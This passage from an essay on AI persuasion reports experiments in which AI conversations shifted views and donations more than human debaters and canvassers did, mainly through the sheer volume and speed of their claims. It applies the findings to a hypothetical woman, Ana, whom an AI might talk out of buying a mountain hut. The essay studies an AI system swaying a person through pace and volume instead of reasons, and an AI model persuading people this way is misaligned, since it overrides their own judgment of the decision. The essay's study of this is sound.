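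In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence more than the control conversation did. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It sent replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's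 claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

These results make it harder to separate advice from override. An AI that sends Ana 37 claims about failed mountain huts in a quarter of an hour has blocked nothing and hidden nothing, and every claim may be true. Yet if the same case would not have persuaded her at the speed of a human friend, then the pace helped persuade her, when the reasons should have done so on their own. One sign of illegitimate persuasion that Carlsmith mentions is that it would have worked whatever its content, but the experiments did not test whether the AI could argue the same person into opposite views.

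The study has limits. The participants had volunteered to discuss policies with strangers for pay, and donating £1 is a much smaller decision than choosing a career. Ana has thought about the hut for a long time, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

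The fading of persuasion helps less when the choice lasts. If the system changes Ana's mind on the day she is due to sign for the hut, the owner may have sold it to someone else by the time her old view returns in the spring. She could protect herself by waiting before she signs and by having the system make its case only once, in a few hundred words, alongside the best case for the hut. It would then leave the subject alone until she had signed or withdrawn. Hackenburg and colleagues report no measurements between the end of a conversation and the follow-up months later, so their study doesn't show how long she should wait.
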